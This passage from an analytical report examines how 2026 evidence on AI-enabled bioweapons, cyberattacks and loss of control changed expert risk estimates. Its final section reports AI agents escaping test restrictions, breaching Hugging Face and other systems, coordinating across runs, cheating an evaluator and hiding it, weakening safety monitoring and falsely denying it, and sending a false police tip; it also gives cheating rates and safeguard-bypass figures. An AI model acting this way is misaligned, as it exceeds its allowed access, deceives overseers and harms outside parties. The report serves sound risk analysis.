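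This result should lower estimates of how much AI helped, but by less than "no significant difference" might suggest, because only nine people completed the core tasks, four of them in the AI group. If AI made no difference, each success was roughly equally likely to come from either group, and the chance of exactly that split is about 25%. If AI doubled people's chances of success, about two-thirds of the successes should have come from the AI group, and the chance of that split falls to about 10%. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 0.4, so someone who had considered a doubling and no effect equally likely should now put the chance of a doubling at about 29%. The same calculation for a tripling gives about 14%.

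The trial is relevant to Anthropic's decision because Claude Opus 4 was one of the available models and the researchers had arranged for the companies' safety filters to be off. The results suggest that Opus 4 didn't turn beginners into competent virologists in two months. They don't show that the precaution was a mistake, because Anthropic had to decide before the trial began, and a moderate effect is still possible.

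Real attackers would face obstacles that the trial left out, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. They might also have more time, more practice with AI or some training in biology. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. This fits the idea that beginners mostly lacked practical skills that are easier to learn by watching. The AI group's confidence in the models fell over the eight weeks, while the group without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them.

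Two other experiments with novices suggest the same thing. At Los Alamos National Laboratory, ten employees without laboratory experience tried a simpler task, half of them with an OpenAI reasoning model. The group with AI did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant, and ten people are too few to show much. In the other experiment, novices with access to several leading models were about four times as accurate on written biology problems as novices with only the internet. AI clearly helped people answer questions, but it was still unclear how much of that help carried over to laboratory work.

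### Whether the trial changed minds

Before the results were public, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists what they expected. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, compared their median forecasts with the outcome:

| | Success with internet only | Success with AI as well |
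|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Virologists, who know the laboratory work best, made the least accurate forecasts. They may have forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. There were only 17 virologists, so the difference could also be due to chance.

Three months later, 65 of the 77 learned the results and gave a second estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, whether accidental or deliberate. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

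The change in forecasts after the trial is some of the best evidence that experts respond to null results as well as alarming ones. Its size seems reasonable, because the trial concerned only one route to an outbreak and gave little reason to lower the part of the estimate that came from laboratory accidents or trained scientists. But the forecasters saw one another's forecasts, and some may have moved towards the group instead of responding to the trial. The study also showed them the result, whereas people who follow the subject through the news are more likely to have seen the claim of a fivefold increase.

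The first round of this survey also casts doubt on that claim. The institute ran it after reporting that o3 had matched the top virologists. If this result had raised forecasts as much as the earlier panel predicted, the new median should have been closer to 1.5%. It was 0.3%, the same as the original baseline, even though the new question was slightly broader, since it also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion in damage. The samples were different, and some participants may not have known about o3. Still, the comparison suggests that people overestimate how much a future test result will worry them, perhaps because a hypothetical breakthrough sounds more decisive than a real one that has changed little in daily life.

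None of these surveys asked people to rank biological weapons against other dangers before and after the trial, so any effect on rankings is uncertain.

### Assessments in 2026

The companies did not relax their policies after the trial. Google DeepMind added its lower threshold for weapons risks two months after Hong and colleagues published the results. This is defensible, because the trial tested models from mid-2025 and developers need to prepare for later ones.

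Attention has also shifted towards people who already have training. In tests that Anthropic reported for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, biologists with doctorates wrote plans for catastrophic scenarios, some with AI and others with only the internet. Those with AI scored an average of 0.64 out of 1, compared with 0.37 for the others, a statistically significant difference. But the assessors did not judge any plan fully workable.

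Trained biologists can recognise bad advice and already have the practical skills that the novices in Active Site's trial lacked, so AI may make them dangerous first. But they are far fewer than novices, and Amodei originally warned that AI would greatly widen the range of people able to mount an attack. Evidence that AI helps specialists write better plans supports a different threat model, with fewer potential attackers who need less help. This evidence also concerns planning, as the RAND and OpenAI experiments did in 2024, and an expert's written plan may overstate what they could do in a laboratory, just as a model's test score can.

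Cybersecurity has since overtaken biology in the companies' most serious public ratings. Astra's "Critical" rating for cyberattacks was a level above the rating OpenAI had given ChatGPT agent for biology. This may be partly because researchers can test hacking quickly and safely on simulated networks, while a laboratory trial takes months and the models it tested are out of date by the time the results appear.

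Repeating Active Site's trial with the models of late 2026 would be more informative than another written test. After learning the first trial's results, forecasters predicted that 7% of novices with AI would complete the core tasks in a 2026 trial, rising to 11% by 2030. If 25% succeeded with AI and only 5% without it, their median estimate of the chance of a major outbreak in 2028 would rise to 0.7%.

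## Cyberattacks after Claude Mythos Preview

Cyberattacks using AI have reportedly caused real harm, while evidence about AI and biological weapons still comes mostly from experiments and forecasts. Anthropic said in April 2026 that AI could make cyberattacks more frequent and destructive, and by late November British officials were reporting a marked rise in attacks that used AI. Those attacks differed somewhat from what the April announcement had led people to expect.

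### What Anthropic reported and why it restricted the model

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious security flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for strong security, was 27 years old. Another had gone undetected for 16 years in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

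An attacker has to find a flaw in a system and then write a program that exploits it. Anthropic worried more about Claude Mythos Preview's ability to write exploits than its ability to find flaws. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) lists the model's skill at building complete attacks as one of the main reasons for restricting it.

Anthropic expected similar models to spread before long, possibly to people who would not use them safely, and wanted to give defenders a head start. It shared the model with 11 partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and with more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also offered up to $100 million of free use. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* says that neither the company nor, as far as it knew, any other developer yet had safeguards strong enough for a general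 release.

Withholding a product costs money, so the decision to restrict the model made the warning more credible. The restriction also advertised the model to security teams, whom Anthropic planned to charge once their free use ran out. On the day of the announcement, Willison (2026) supported the restriction in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, but others suspected exaggeration.

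Two months later, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well models exploit flaws. On the combined measure, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months.

Epoch AI was less sure that the model was much better at finding flaws. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws on record was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But companies were also spending far more to find flaws, and earlier models might have found many of the same ones with that budget. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited code library, had already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms, and the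 lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than the earlier tools.

### How agencies, regulators and researchers responded

In May 2025, before the announcement, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judged that AI would "almost certainly" make parts of cyber intrusions more effective and efficient. It expected AI tools to help attackers exploit known flaws by 2027, and saw a "realistic possibility" that critical systems would become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by then, according to UKAuthority's *NCSC sounds warning over AI threat to critical national infrastructure*. In June 2026, after the announcement, the NCSC's chief executive said that by 2028 attackers would "likely" use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*.

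On the British government's probability scale, "realistic possibility" means roughly 40% to 50% and "likely" means 55% to 75%. The change of wording could therefore reflect a small increase in estimated probability. The two judgements also concern different events, and the second allows an extra year.

Officials' statements about timing changed more clearly. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, said AI would transform cyberattack and defence, and that "the timeline is not years, it is months". In November the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of an unprecedented rise in incidents in the coming months, as Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. Horne attributed this to people now being able to find and exploit long-tolerated flaws on an enormous scale, rather than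 to new kinds of attack invented by AI. This is close to the agency's 2025 threat model. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) likewise predicts faster and more efficient attackers with much the same goals. The agency seems to have changed its mind mainly about how soon the danger would arrive.

The chair of the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system for the G20, expressed similar concerns, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). The US government went further, suspending foreign nationals' access to two newer Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, on June 12, as the Forecasting Research Institute noted. The institute's expert panel had finished answering questions two days earlier, and the median panelist had given a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict an AI system's initial release on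 safety grounds by 2030. The suspension did not count as such a restriction because Anthropic had already released the models.

The UK AI Security Institute had started to revise its expectations before April. It measures the length of the cybersecurity tasks that models can complete by how long human experts would need to do them. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). Over a year, the first rate would multiply the length by about 2.8 and the second by about 5.9. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster projection.

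None of these bodies published a ranking of AI risks both before and after Mythos Preview. Their statements show that they saw cyberattacks as more urgent than before, but not that cyberattacks overtook another risk. The specialists in the MIT study had already ranked weapons and cyberattacks near the top in late 2025.

### The AI Security Institute's test networks

The AI Security Institute tests models by having them attack simulated company networks without human help. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports the institute's first results for Mythos Preview, which come from a small, weakly defended network called The Last Ones. The attack has 32 steps, and the institute estimated that people would need 20 hours to complete it.

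| Model | Network | Complete successes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | Cooling Tower (industrial controls) | None |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy (hardened) | None |
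| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's partners had been using the later version since April 7, so the institute's first report understated the capability they already had, and the later version's higher score did not show further progress during the spring. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* nevertheless presented the results as a breakthrough. Each version also had only ten attempts, so chance could easily explain the difference between three successes and six.

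GPT-5.5's result was better evidence of a general trend because it came from a different company. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports the institute's view that cyberattack skills increasingly emerge as a by-product of models getting better at programming and acting autonomously. If so, a model may become able to hack even if its developer never trains it to.

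Zero Energy was a much harder test. The institute spent five months building it, and the NCSC reviewed the design. Unlike earlier networks, it contained no deliberate weak route for models to find. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026) describes how both models found their own way through. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The five hours in the headline refers to the fastest run.

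Several conditions made the test easier than a real attack. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists them:

- The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what a member of the public could do with the released version.
- The network had automated security controls but no team watching for intruders. The test therefore can't show whether the models would have escaped notice or caused lasting damage.
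- A setup error gave the models more access than the institute intended. They had no login details, but they effectively started as an attacker who already had a foothold.
- The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users. This left the models less to search, but also fewer ways in.

Twelve successes in 12 runs would be unlikely if the model's true success rate on this network were below about 78%. But all 12 runs were on the same network, so they are much stronger evidence of the model's reliability there than of how many real companies it could break into. The institute still called the result "a floor, not a ceiling", because the models may be capable of more than this test required.

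In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular reports testing the model on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 63% of the time on easy challenges and 39% on hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any of the "Elite" challenges. These failures show limits that the perfect score on Zero Energy does not, although the comparison did not include the stronger model, GPT-6.2 Astra.

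### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

Astra received OpenAI's "Critical" rating for cybersecurity in September. A model reaches this level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal.

The institute's results support the rating mainly through the second criterion. Neither criterion covers how many criminals can get the model or how many companies would fail to stop them, so the rating is a judgement about capability, not a forecast of harm.

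Access depends partly on the safeguards that the institute had switched off. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that, in tests of attempts to get round these safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. At Astra's rate, eight independent attempts would give an attacker about an even chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, but a high refusal rate still only delays a persistent attacker unless somebody notices the attempts. OpenAI also monitors accounts across conversations and restricts those it considers risky.

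### The attacks of autumn 2026

For months after April, software companies fixed far more flaws, but officials saw no matching rise in attacks. This was still true in late September and on November 3, according to Martin's reports. But on November 24 the NCSC said it had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, as Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*.

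The two November statements are compatible because the earlier one compared attacks with the surge in newly found flaws, while the later one was about attacks that used AI, some of which may have replaced attacks by other means. Reports from victims also take time to arrive.

The agency said that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" and that the AI agents' tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. AI made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, so organisations that neglected basic security had less room for error. The attackers mostly combined widely available hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones.

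Mythos Preview therefore probably did not cause most of these attacks, even though they followed it. The model and the attacks both came from the same general progress in AI. Anthropic could restrict criminals' access to its own model, but not to the open models they were using instead.

By Martin's account, organisations in several sectors were reporting AI-assisted incidents to the agency.

Warnings about AI may have increased the number of these reports. After a summer of alarming news, breached companies were more likely to look for signs of AI and to tell the authorities. A rise in attacks attributed to AI is therefore weaker evidence of growing harm than a rise in total breaches would be.

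NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warns that Britain faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. The forecast shows how urgent officials consider the danger, but it is not evidence that harm has already occurred.

### Forecasts of cybercrime losses

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel in May and June 2026, after Mythos Preview but before the autumn attacks. Panelists predicted how much money people would report to the FBI as lost to cybercrime. The total was nearly $21 billion in 2025. These are the median experts' forecasts:

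| Year | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion |
| 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion |
| 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

Losses would more than double by 2031 even if AI progressed slowly, and rapid progress would add $24 billion. Most of the total therefore does not depend on how fast AI improves.

Both forecasts are also lower than a simple extrapolation. Reported losses rose about 27% a year, from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025, and would reach about $87 billion after another six years at that rate. The median expert expected growth to slow to about 14% a year with slow AI progress and 22% with rapid progress. However, the panel gave a one-in-four chance of losses of at least $93 billion in the rapid scenario.

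Many panelists expected deception, such as deepfakes, automated targeting and personalised messages, to be a main cause of the losses. A model's skill at breaking into networks has little to do with whether someone believes a cloned voice on the phone. The forecasts are therefore a poor measure of the danger that Mythos Preview demonstrated. They also leave out losses that nobody reports to the FBI and harm that is hard to price, such as a hospital cancelling operations. Anthropic put the worldwide cost of cybercrime at perhaps $500 billion a year, more than 20 times the FBI's figure for 2025.

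### Whether defenders gain as much as attackers

Sceptics point out that the same skills help people repair software. WVU's *Mythos AI is a cybersecurity threat but it doesn’t rewrite the rules* (2026) presents the academic Mohammad Ahmad's view that the model has remarkable defensive abilities as well as dangerous ones. Defenders have used such abilities. Horne said the developers of Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in a month. Palo Alto Networks, one of Anthropic's partners, reported that the latest models had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks. Attackers can't use flaws that defenders have already repaired, so software could become safer in the long run.

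Dave Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, replied in September that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers. He cited security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are technical while defenders' problems are political. An attacker who uses an AI agent doesn't mind if it crashes the target's computers. A hospital that ran one on its own network could put patients at risk, so its staff have to test changes and get permission before making them.

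Security updates also protect only those who install them. Suppose attackers can work out how to exploit a flaw ten days after the release of the update that fixes it, and AI shortens this to five. An organisation that takes 30 days to install updates was exposed for 20 days and is now exposed for 25. One that takes seven days used to be safe and is now exposed for two. Faster attacks endanger organisations that used to install updates quickly enough. The record number of updates also gives everyone more to install.

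The benefits to defenders are also uneven. The first organisations to receive Mythos Preview included some of the world's richest technology companies. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* argues for money and expertise to protect volunteer software projects, small businesses and the ageing systems that run water and electricity supplies. The national security practitioners IST surveyed named speed of response as the biggest gap in defending against AI threats, and better tools for finding flaws don't close that gap by themselves.

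In the autumn of 2026, AI-assisted attacks rose even as companies patched software at record speed. This suggests that attackers had the advantage against poorly defended targets, though the sceptics may be right about the long run.

### What the evidence justified in April and in December

The case for ranking cyberattacks higher was much stronger in December than in April, because the new evidence covered more of the steps between a capable model and serious harm.

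| Link | Evidence in April 2026 | Further evidence by early December |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Strong for weakly defended networks | Strong for a hardened network without active defenders |
| Access | Little: Anthropic had restricted the model | Strong for cheaper models; less for the best ones |
| Intent | Little new: criminals and hostile states were already active | Some: a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks |
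| Failure of defences | Moderate: serious flaws in widely used software | Strong for organisations with poor basic security |
| Damage | None | Some: incidents in several sectors, but little evidence of how costly they were |

An expert who had followed the trend in test scores should have expected a model as good as Mythos Preview by about November 2026. Its arrival in April was therefore little reason to raise estimates of the long-run probability of harm, but it was a good reason to act sooner, because defenders had lost about seven months and Anthropic thought the defenders' work might take years. The Five Eyes' emphasis on months instead of years was the right kind of response.

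The autumn reports also justified raising the probability, since they showed that attackers had access to capable enough models and that many defences were failing. But they fit the NCSC's May 2025 assessment, which emphasised known flaws, better than they fit the vivid picture of an AI discovering unknown flaws in every operating system. Attacks through unknown flaws are harder to detect, so some may have gone unnoticed.

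The reported harm also falls far short of the MIT study's definition of a catastrophe. The autumn attacks are fairly good evidence that AI will make moderately harmful attacks more common, but much weaker evidence about whether any attack could be catastrophic. In December 2026 an expert could reasonably call cyberattacks the most urgent AI risk and still think biological weapons are more likely to kill millions.

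## Loss of control after the agent incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without any criminal directing them. By the autumn, well-known researchers were publicly putting the chance of human extinction or an AI takeover at around 10%. The order of events suggests that most of them had ranked loss of control highly before the intrusion.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
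| August–September 2025 | 20 of 25 researchers name automated AI research among the most severe and urgent AI risks |
| May–July 2026 | OpenAI's agents get out of internal tests and into Hugging Face's systems |
| July 28, 2026 | AI company employees publish a letter about pacing automated AI research |
| September 2026 | Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic; Evan Hubinger, Paul Christiano and Neel Nanda give estimates; Dario Amodei calls for a slowdown |
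| October 2026 | OpenAI releases hundreds of mathematical results; OpenAI and Anthropic disclose more incidents |
| November 2026 | Christiano warns of a takeover within three years; Amodei proposes legislation |
| December 2026 | Gray Swan, a security startup, publishes cheating rates for AI agents |

### What researchers said a year earlier

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere about a feedback loop in which AI systems do AI research and build better successors, which speeds up the next round. Twenty of the 25 called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. The interviews took place in August and September 2025, well before the Hugging Face intrusion, so the intrusion can't have caused that ranking.

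The 80% figure is weak evidence of what AI researchers in general think. The team invited 182 people, found some of them by searching for papers on "recursive self-improvement" and "intelligence explosion", and asked others to recommend colleagues. It then interviewed each participant on the subject for 40 to 60 minutes. When the UCL team asked a much broader group an open question in 2024, only about 3% named existential risk.

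The 20 researchers didn't all have loss of control in mind either. In 18 transcripts, participants said automated research would amplify every other AI risk, and in 17 they feared that institutions would fall behind. Six participants raised the concentration of power, and six raised people losing their jobs or relevance. Someone who mainly fears engineered viruses could therefore rank automated research first, because it would bring better virus-making tools sooner.

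Looking back on the project in August 2026, lead interviewer Field (2026) writes in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* that 16 of the 25 interviewees had expressed doubts about "recursive" improvement, in which gains would compound into a runaway process. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Interviewees explained this gap in three ways: believers choose to work at the companies, company staff see progress first-hand, and companies have reasons to exaggerate. Of these, only seeing progress first-hand is a reason to trust the company researchers more.

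The interviewers also asked people what would change their minds. Answers included an AI system working alone on a 40-hour task, discovering a new algorithm, or training a model by itself. Naming such milestones in advance makes a later change of mind easier to trust. Field counts top results at the International Mathematical Olympiad among the milestones AI has passed since the interviews, but models had already reached gold-medal level in July 2025, shortly before the interviews began.

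### The intrusion and the later disclosures

The fullest public assessment of the intrusion comes from a scientific panel that the UN General Assembly set up. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) summarises the panel's brief of September 21. Between May and July, agents in OpenAI's training and cybersecurity tests got past network restrictions and communicated between runs that OpenAI had meant to keep separate. They cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it, and compromised parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. Nobody directed the individual steps. OpenAI wiped the agents' message board, but the agents built a new one within days of the tests restarting.

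OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand what it meant, and an audit in July revealed the rest. The panel called the incident an early warning of one route to loss of control. It added that stopping these agents did not guarantee that people could control more capable ones.

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests. It found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. On October 9 it reported further unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most of these cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. One model had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders.

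Fortune reported that OpenAI had published 19 cases by mid-October. In one, an agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, but the Australian government learned of it only in September. Most of the 19 cases dated from May or June. The headlines in September and October therefore reflected the disclosure of earlier incidents more than new ones, and anyone who grew more worried with each headline was partly reacting to when the cases were published.

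### The July letter and the September warnings

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) warned that AI companies could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control them. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that would make a slowdown possible, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The page lists 1,171 employees of AI companies, and Field reports 1,224 by August 11.

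The letter appeared in the same month as the intrusion but mentions no incident. Some signatories added personal reasons, and many of these concern speed. Matthew Rahtz, an engineer at Google, wrote that the recent pace had been a shock even after three years of testing AI capabilities. The intrusion may have persuaded some people to sign the letter, but its stated case is based on what AI can do.

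Coxon resigned on September 8 after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports his argument that researchers at these companies see the hazards clearly but carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster. According to *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’* (Chivers, 2026), he singled out Anthropic, which he said is racing because it believes it is the only responsible developer.

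Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, which means getting AI that is far more capable than people to do what people intend. He also called the risk from existing models low and did not explain how extinction would happen, GDN Online reported.

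These warnings reached an enormous audience. Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views, and Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes millions of people discovering that AI researchers routinely discuss such odds. The public's sense of the danger changed in a week. The researchers' own views had changed much less, as their earlier positions show:

| Person | Earlier position | Position in autumn 2026 | What changed |
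|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | Published on models with hidden aims in 2019 | Above 10% for extinction within a decade | Publicity; no evidence of a higher estimate |
| Nanda (Google DeepMind) | Already worked on AI safety | At least 10% for extinction | Publicity; no evidence of a higher estimate |
| Coxon | Worked on training models at both companies | Left the industry; gave no number | His willingness to take part |
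| Amodei | In 2023, thought the long-term danger too distant for policymakers | Wants the industry to slow down | Timing |
| Christiano | In 2023, 22% for an AI takeover, with no deadline | 15% within three years | Mostly timing |

Hubinger and Nanda each stated how high they thought the risk was, but neither said it had risen. Journalists could easily mistake two such statements in one month for changes of mind.

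The statements were not independent either. Hubinger was answering Coxon, and both followed similar warnings by Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders a few days earlier, as *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* points out (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). In November, Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, cited a Christiano interview in *Timelines are getting crazy short* as a further reason to expect rapid change (Häggström, 2026).

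In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) writes that until recently he had worried more about climate change than about AI. Then Jacob Tsimerman, who had just won a Fields Medal, gave up mathematical research for AI safety and invited Gowers onto an advisory panel. Gowers accepted because he did not know how worried he ought to be about AI and decided to find out.

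Amodei published his first essay on pacing within days of Coxon's resignation. He called on the industry to slow improvements to its most advanced models and promised outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access at Anthropic. Altman promised the same access at OpenAI. In November, Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training. He also suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one, but he still opposes a general pause.

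### Christiano's estimates

Christiano is the best case for studying a change of mind because he has published risk estimates at three dates and explained his reasons. He helped invent the method of training AI from human feedback and co-wrote an influential paper on AI safety with Amodei in 2016 (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). On September 9, in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimated the risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years.

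In November, Christiano told an audience in Toronto that the risk of an AI takeover within three years was high. A week later, in the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he described the risk over the next year as "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". Headlines reported this as about 10%, for example *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). His estimate appeared to have more than doubled in ten weeks.

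But 4% is proportionally closer to 10% than to 1%, since 10% is two and a half times 4% and 4% is four times 1%. Christiano had also warned in 2023 that his numbers were imprecise, and that he might say 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after, usually without new evidence. Moving from 33% to 66% multiplies the odds by about four, while moving from 4% to 10% multiplies them by less than three. The figures alone are therefore weak evidence that he had become more worried.

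His reasons are better evidence, and all of them are evidence of AI capability. He said in November that the prospect of very powerful AI had been on his mind, especially in the previous few weeks. According to Constantin, he pointed to hundreds of mathematical results from OpenAI and Anthropic systems in about a month, and to a finding by METR, the testing nonprofit. Patel's episode guide summarises METR's message as AI progress having doubled.

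Christiano's view of how dangerous superintelligence would be may not have changed. In 2023 he put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if nobody tried to prevent it. In November 2026 he saw perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers did not slow down. Multiplying the two gives about 17%, which fits his remark that racing ahead without precautions would make the risk significantly more than 10%. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, observes that Christiano might have described much the same world in 2016, except for the timing.

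Christiano's 15% over three years is also not directly comparable with Hubinger's figure, because it is an estimate for takeover rather than extinction. A takeover need not kill everyone, and in 2023 Christiano thought most people would die in about half of the takeovers he considered.

### Evidence about capability

Christiano's argument for urgency starts with full automation of AI research. OpenAI has predicted that AI might be capable of this within 18 months, and Christiano thinks it could take from several months to several years. Each improvement would then increase the number and quality of automated researchers. If that effect outweighed diminishing returns and shortages of computing power, six months could bring more progress in algorithms than there has been in the nearly ten years since researchers developed the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. He expects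 the result to be superintelligence.

The events of 2026 mostly concern the start of that argument. Some researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues had doubted that language models could produce the most original ideas. OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in October is strong evidence that they can. According to Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the problem for years, the proof uses a completely new construction.

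Two interviewees had instead said the hard part was telling good ideas from bad ones. The proofs are less informative about that, because a computer can check a mathematical proof, but testing an idea for a better AI model may require an expensive training run. AI companies have some direct evidence of faster research. Field reports that Anthropic's engineers write eight times as much code as they would without AI tools, though the company says this probably doesn't make them eight times as productive.

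Whether the improvements would compound is still largely a guess. Christiano himself calls the existing evidence very uncertain. In 2025, 16 of the 25 interviewees questioned this step, and a mathematical proof can't settle it.

### Evidence about propensity

Safety researchers argued for years that training could produce agents that undermine human control. Developers train agents with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many actions and the training strengthens whatever earns a high score. Christiano worries that this could teach agents to seek resources and hide what they have done whenever doing so raises the score. The incidents of 2026 added real-world evidence to the theory and laboratory demonstrations behind this concern. As in the earlier likelihood-ratio example, such evidence is stronger than bad behaviour in a scenario that researchers built to elicit it.

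Anthropic's search gives a rough indication of how common the behaviour is, which the incidents alone do not. It found four incidents in 141,000 transcripts, or about one in 35,000. At that rate, a million runs a day would produce about 28 incidents a day. The true rate in ordinary use could be much lower, because many tasks give an agent no reason to attack anything, or higher if the search missed cases.

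Gray Swan measured a milder kind of misbehaviour in 25 scenarios. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026) gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on its task:

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The highest cheating rate is almost 80 times the lowest. GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the most capable models, cheated least, so cheating doesn't simply increase with capability, and training probably makes a large difference. This is moderately reassuring, and experts who raised their estimates after the intrusion should also take it into account.

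A low rate of cheating is not very strong evidence, though. An agent with an independent 0.8% chance of cheating on each run has about a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 runs. A capable model may also behave well because it recognises a test, or cheat in ways that the testers miss. And most cheating on a task is very different from trying to seize control. Low rates are therefore better evidence about the reliability of today's agents than about the aims of a future superintelligence.

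### Evidence that oversight can fail

The incidents of 2026 gave outsiders their first several examples of how quickly a developer notices that its agents are acting against its intentions. About two months passed between the first signs of OpenAI's problem and the audit that explained it. Anthropic also took two months to detect and report the false police tip. On October 20, OpenAI described two further cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so.

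This is the newest of the evidence, since experts had already expected AI to improve and had long discussed misaligned agents.

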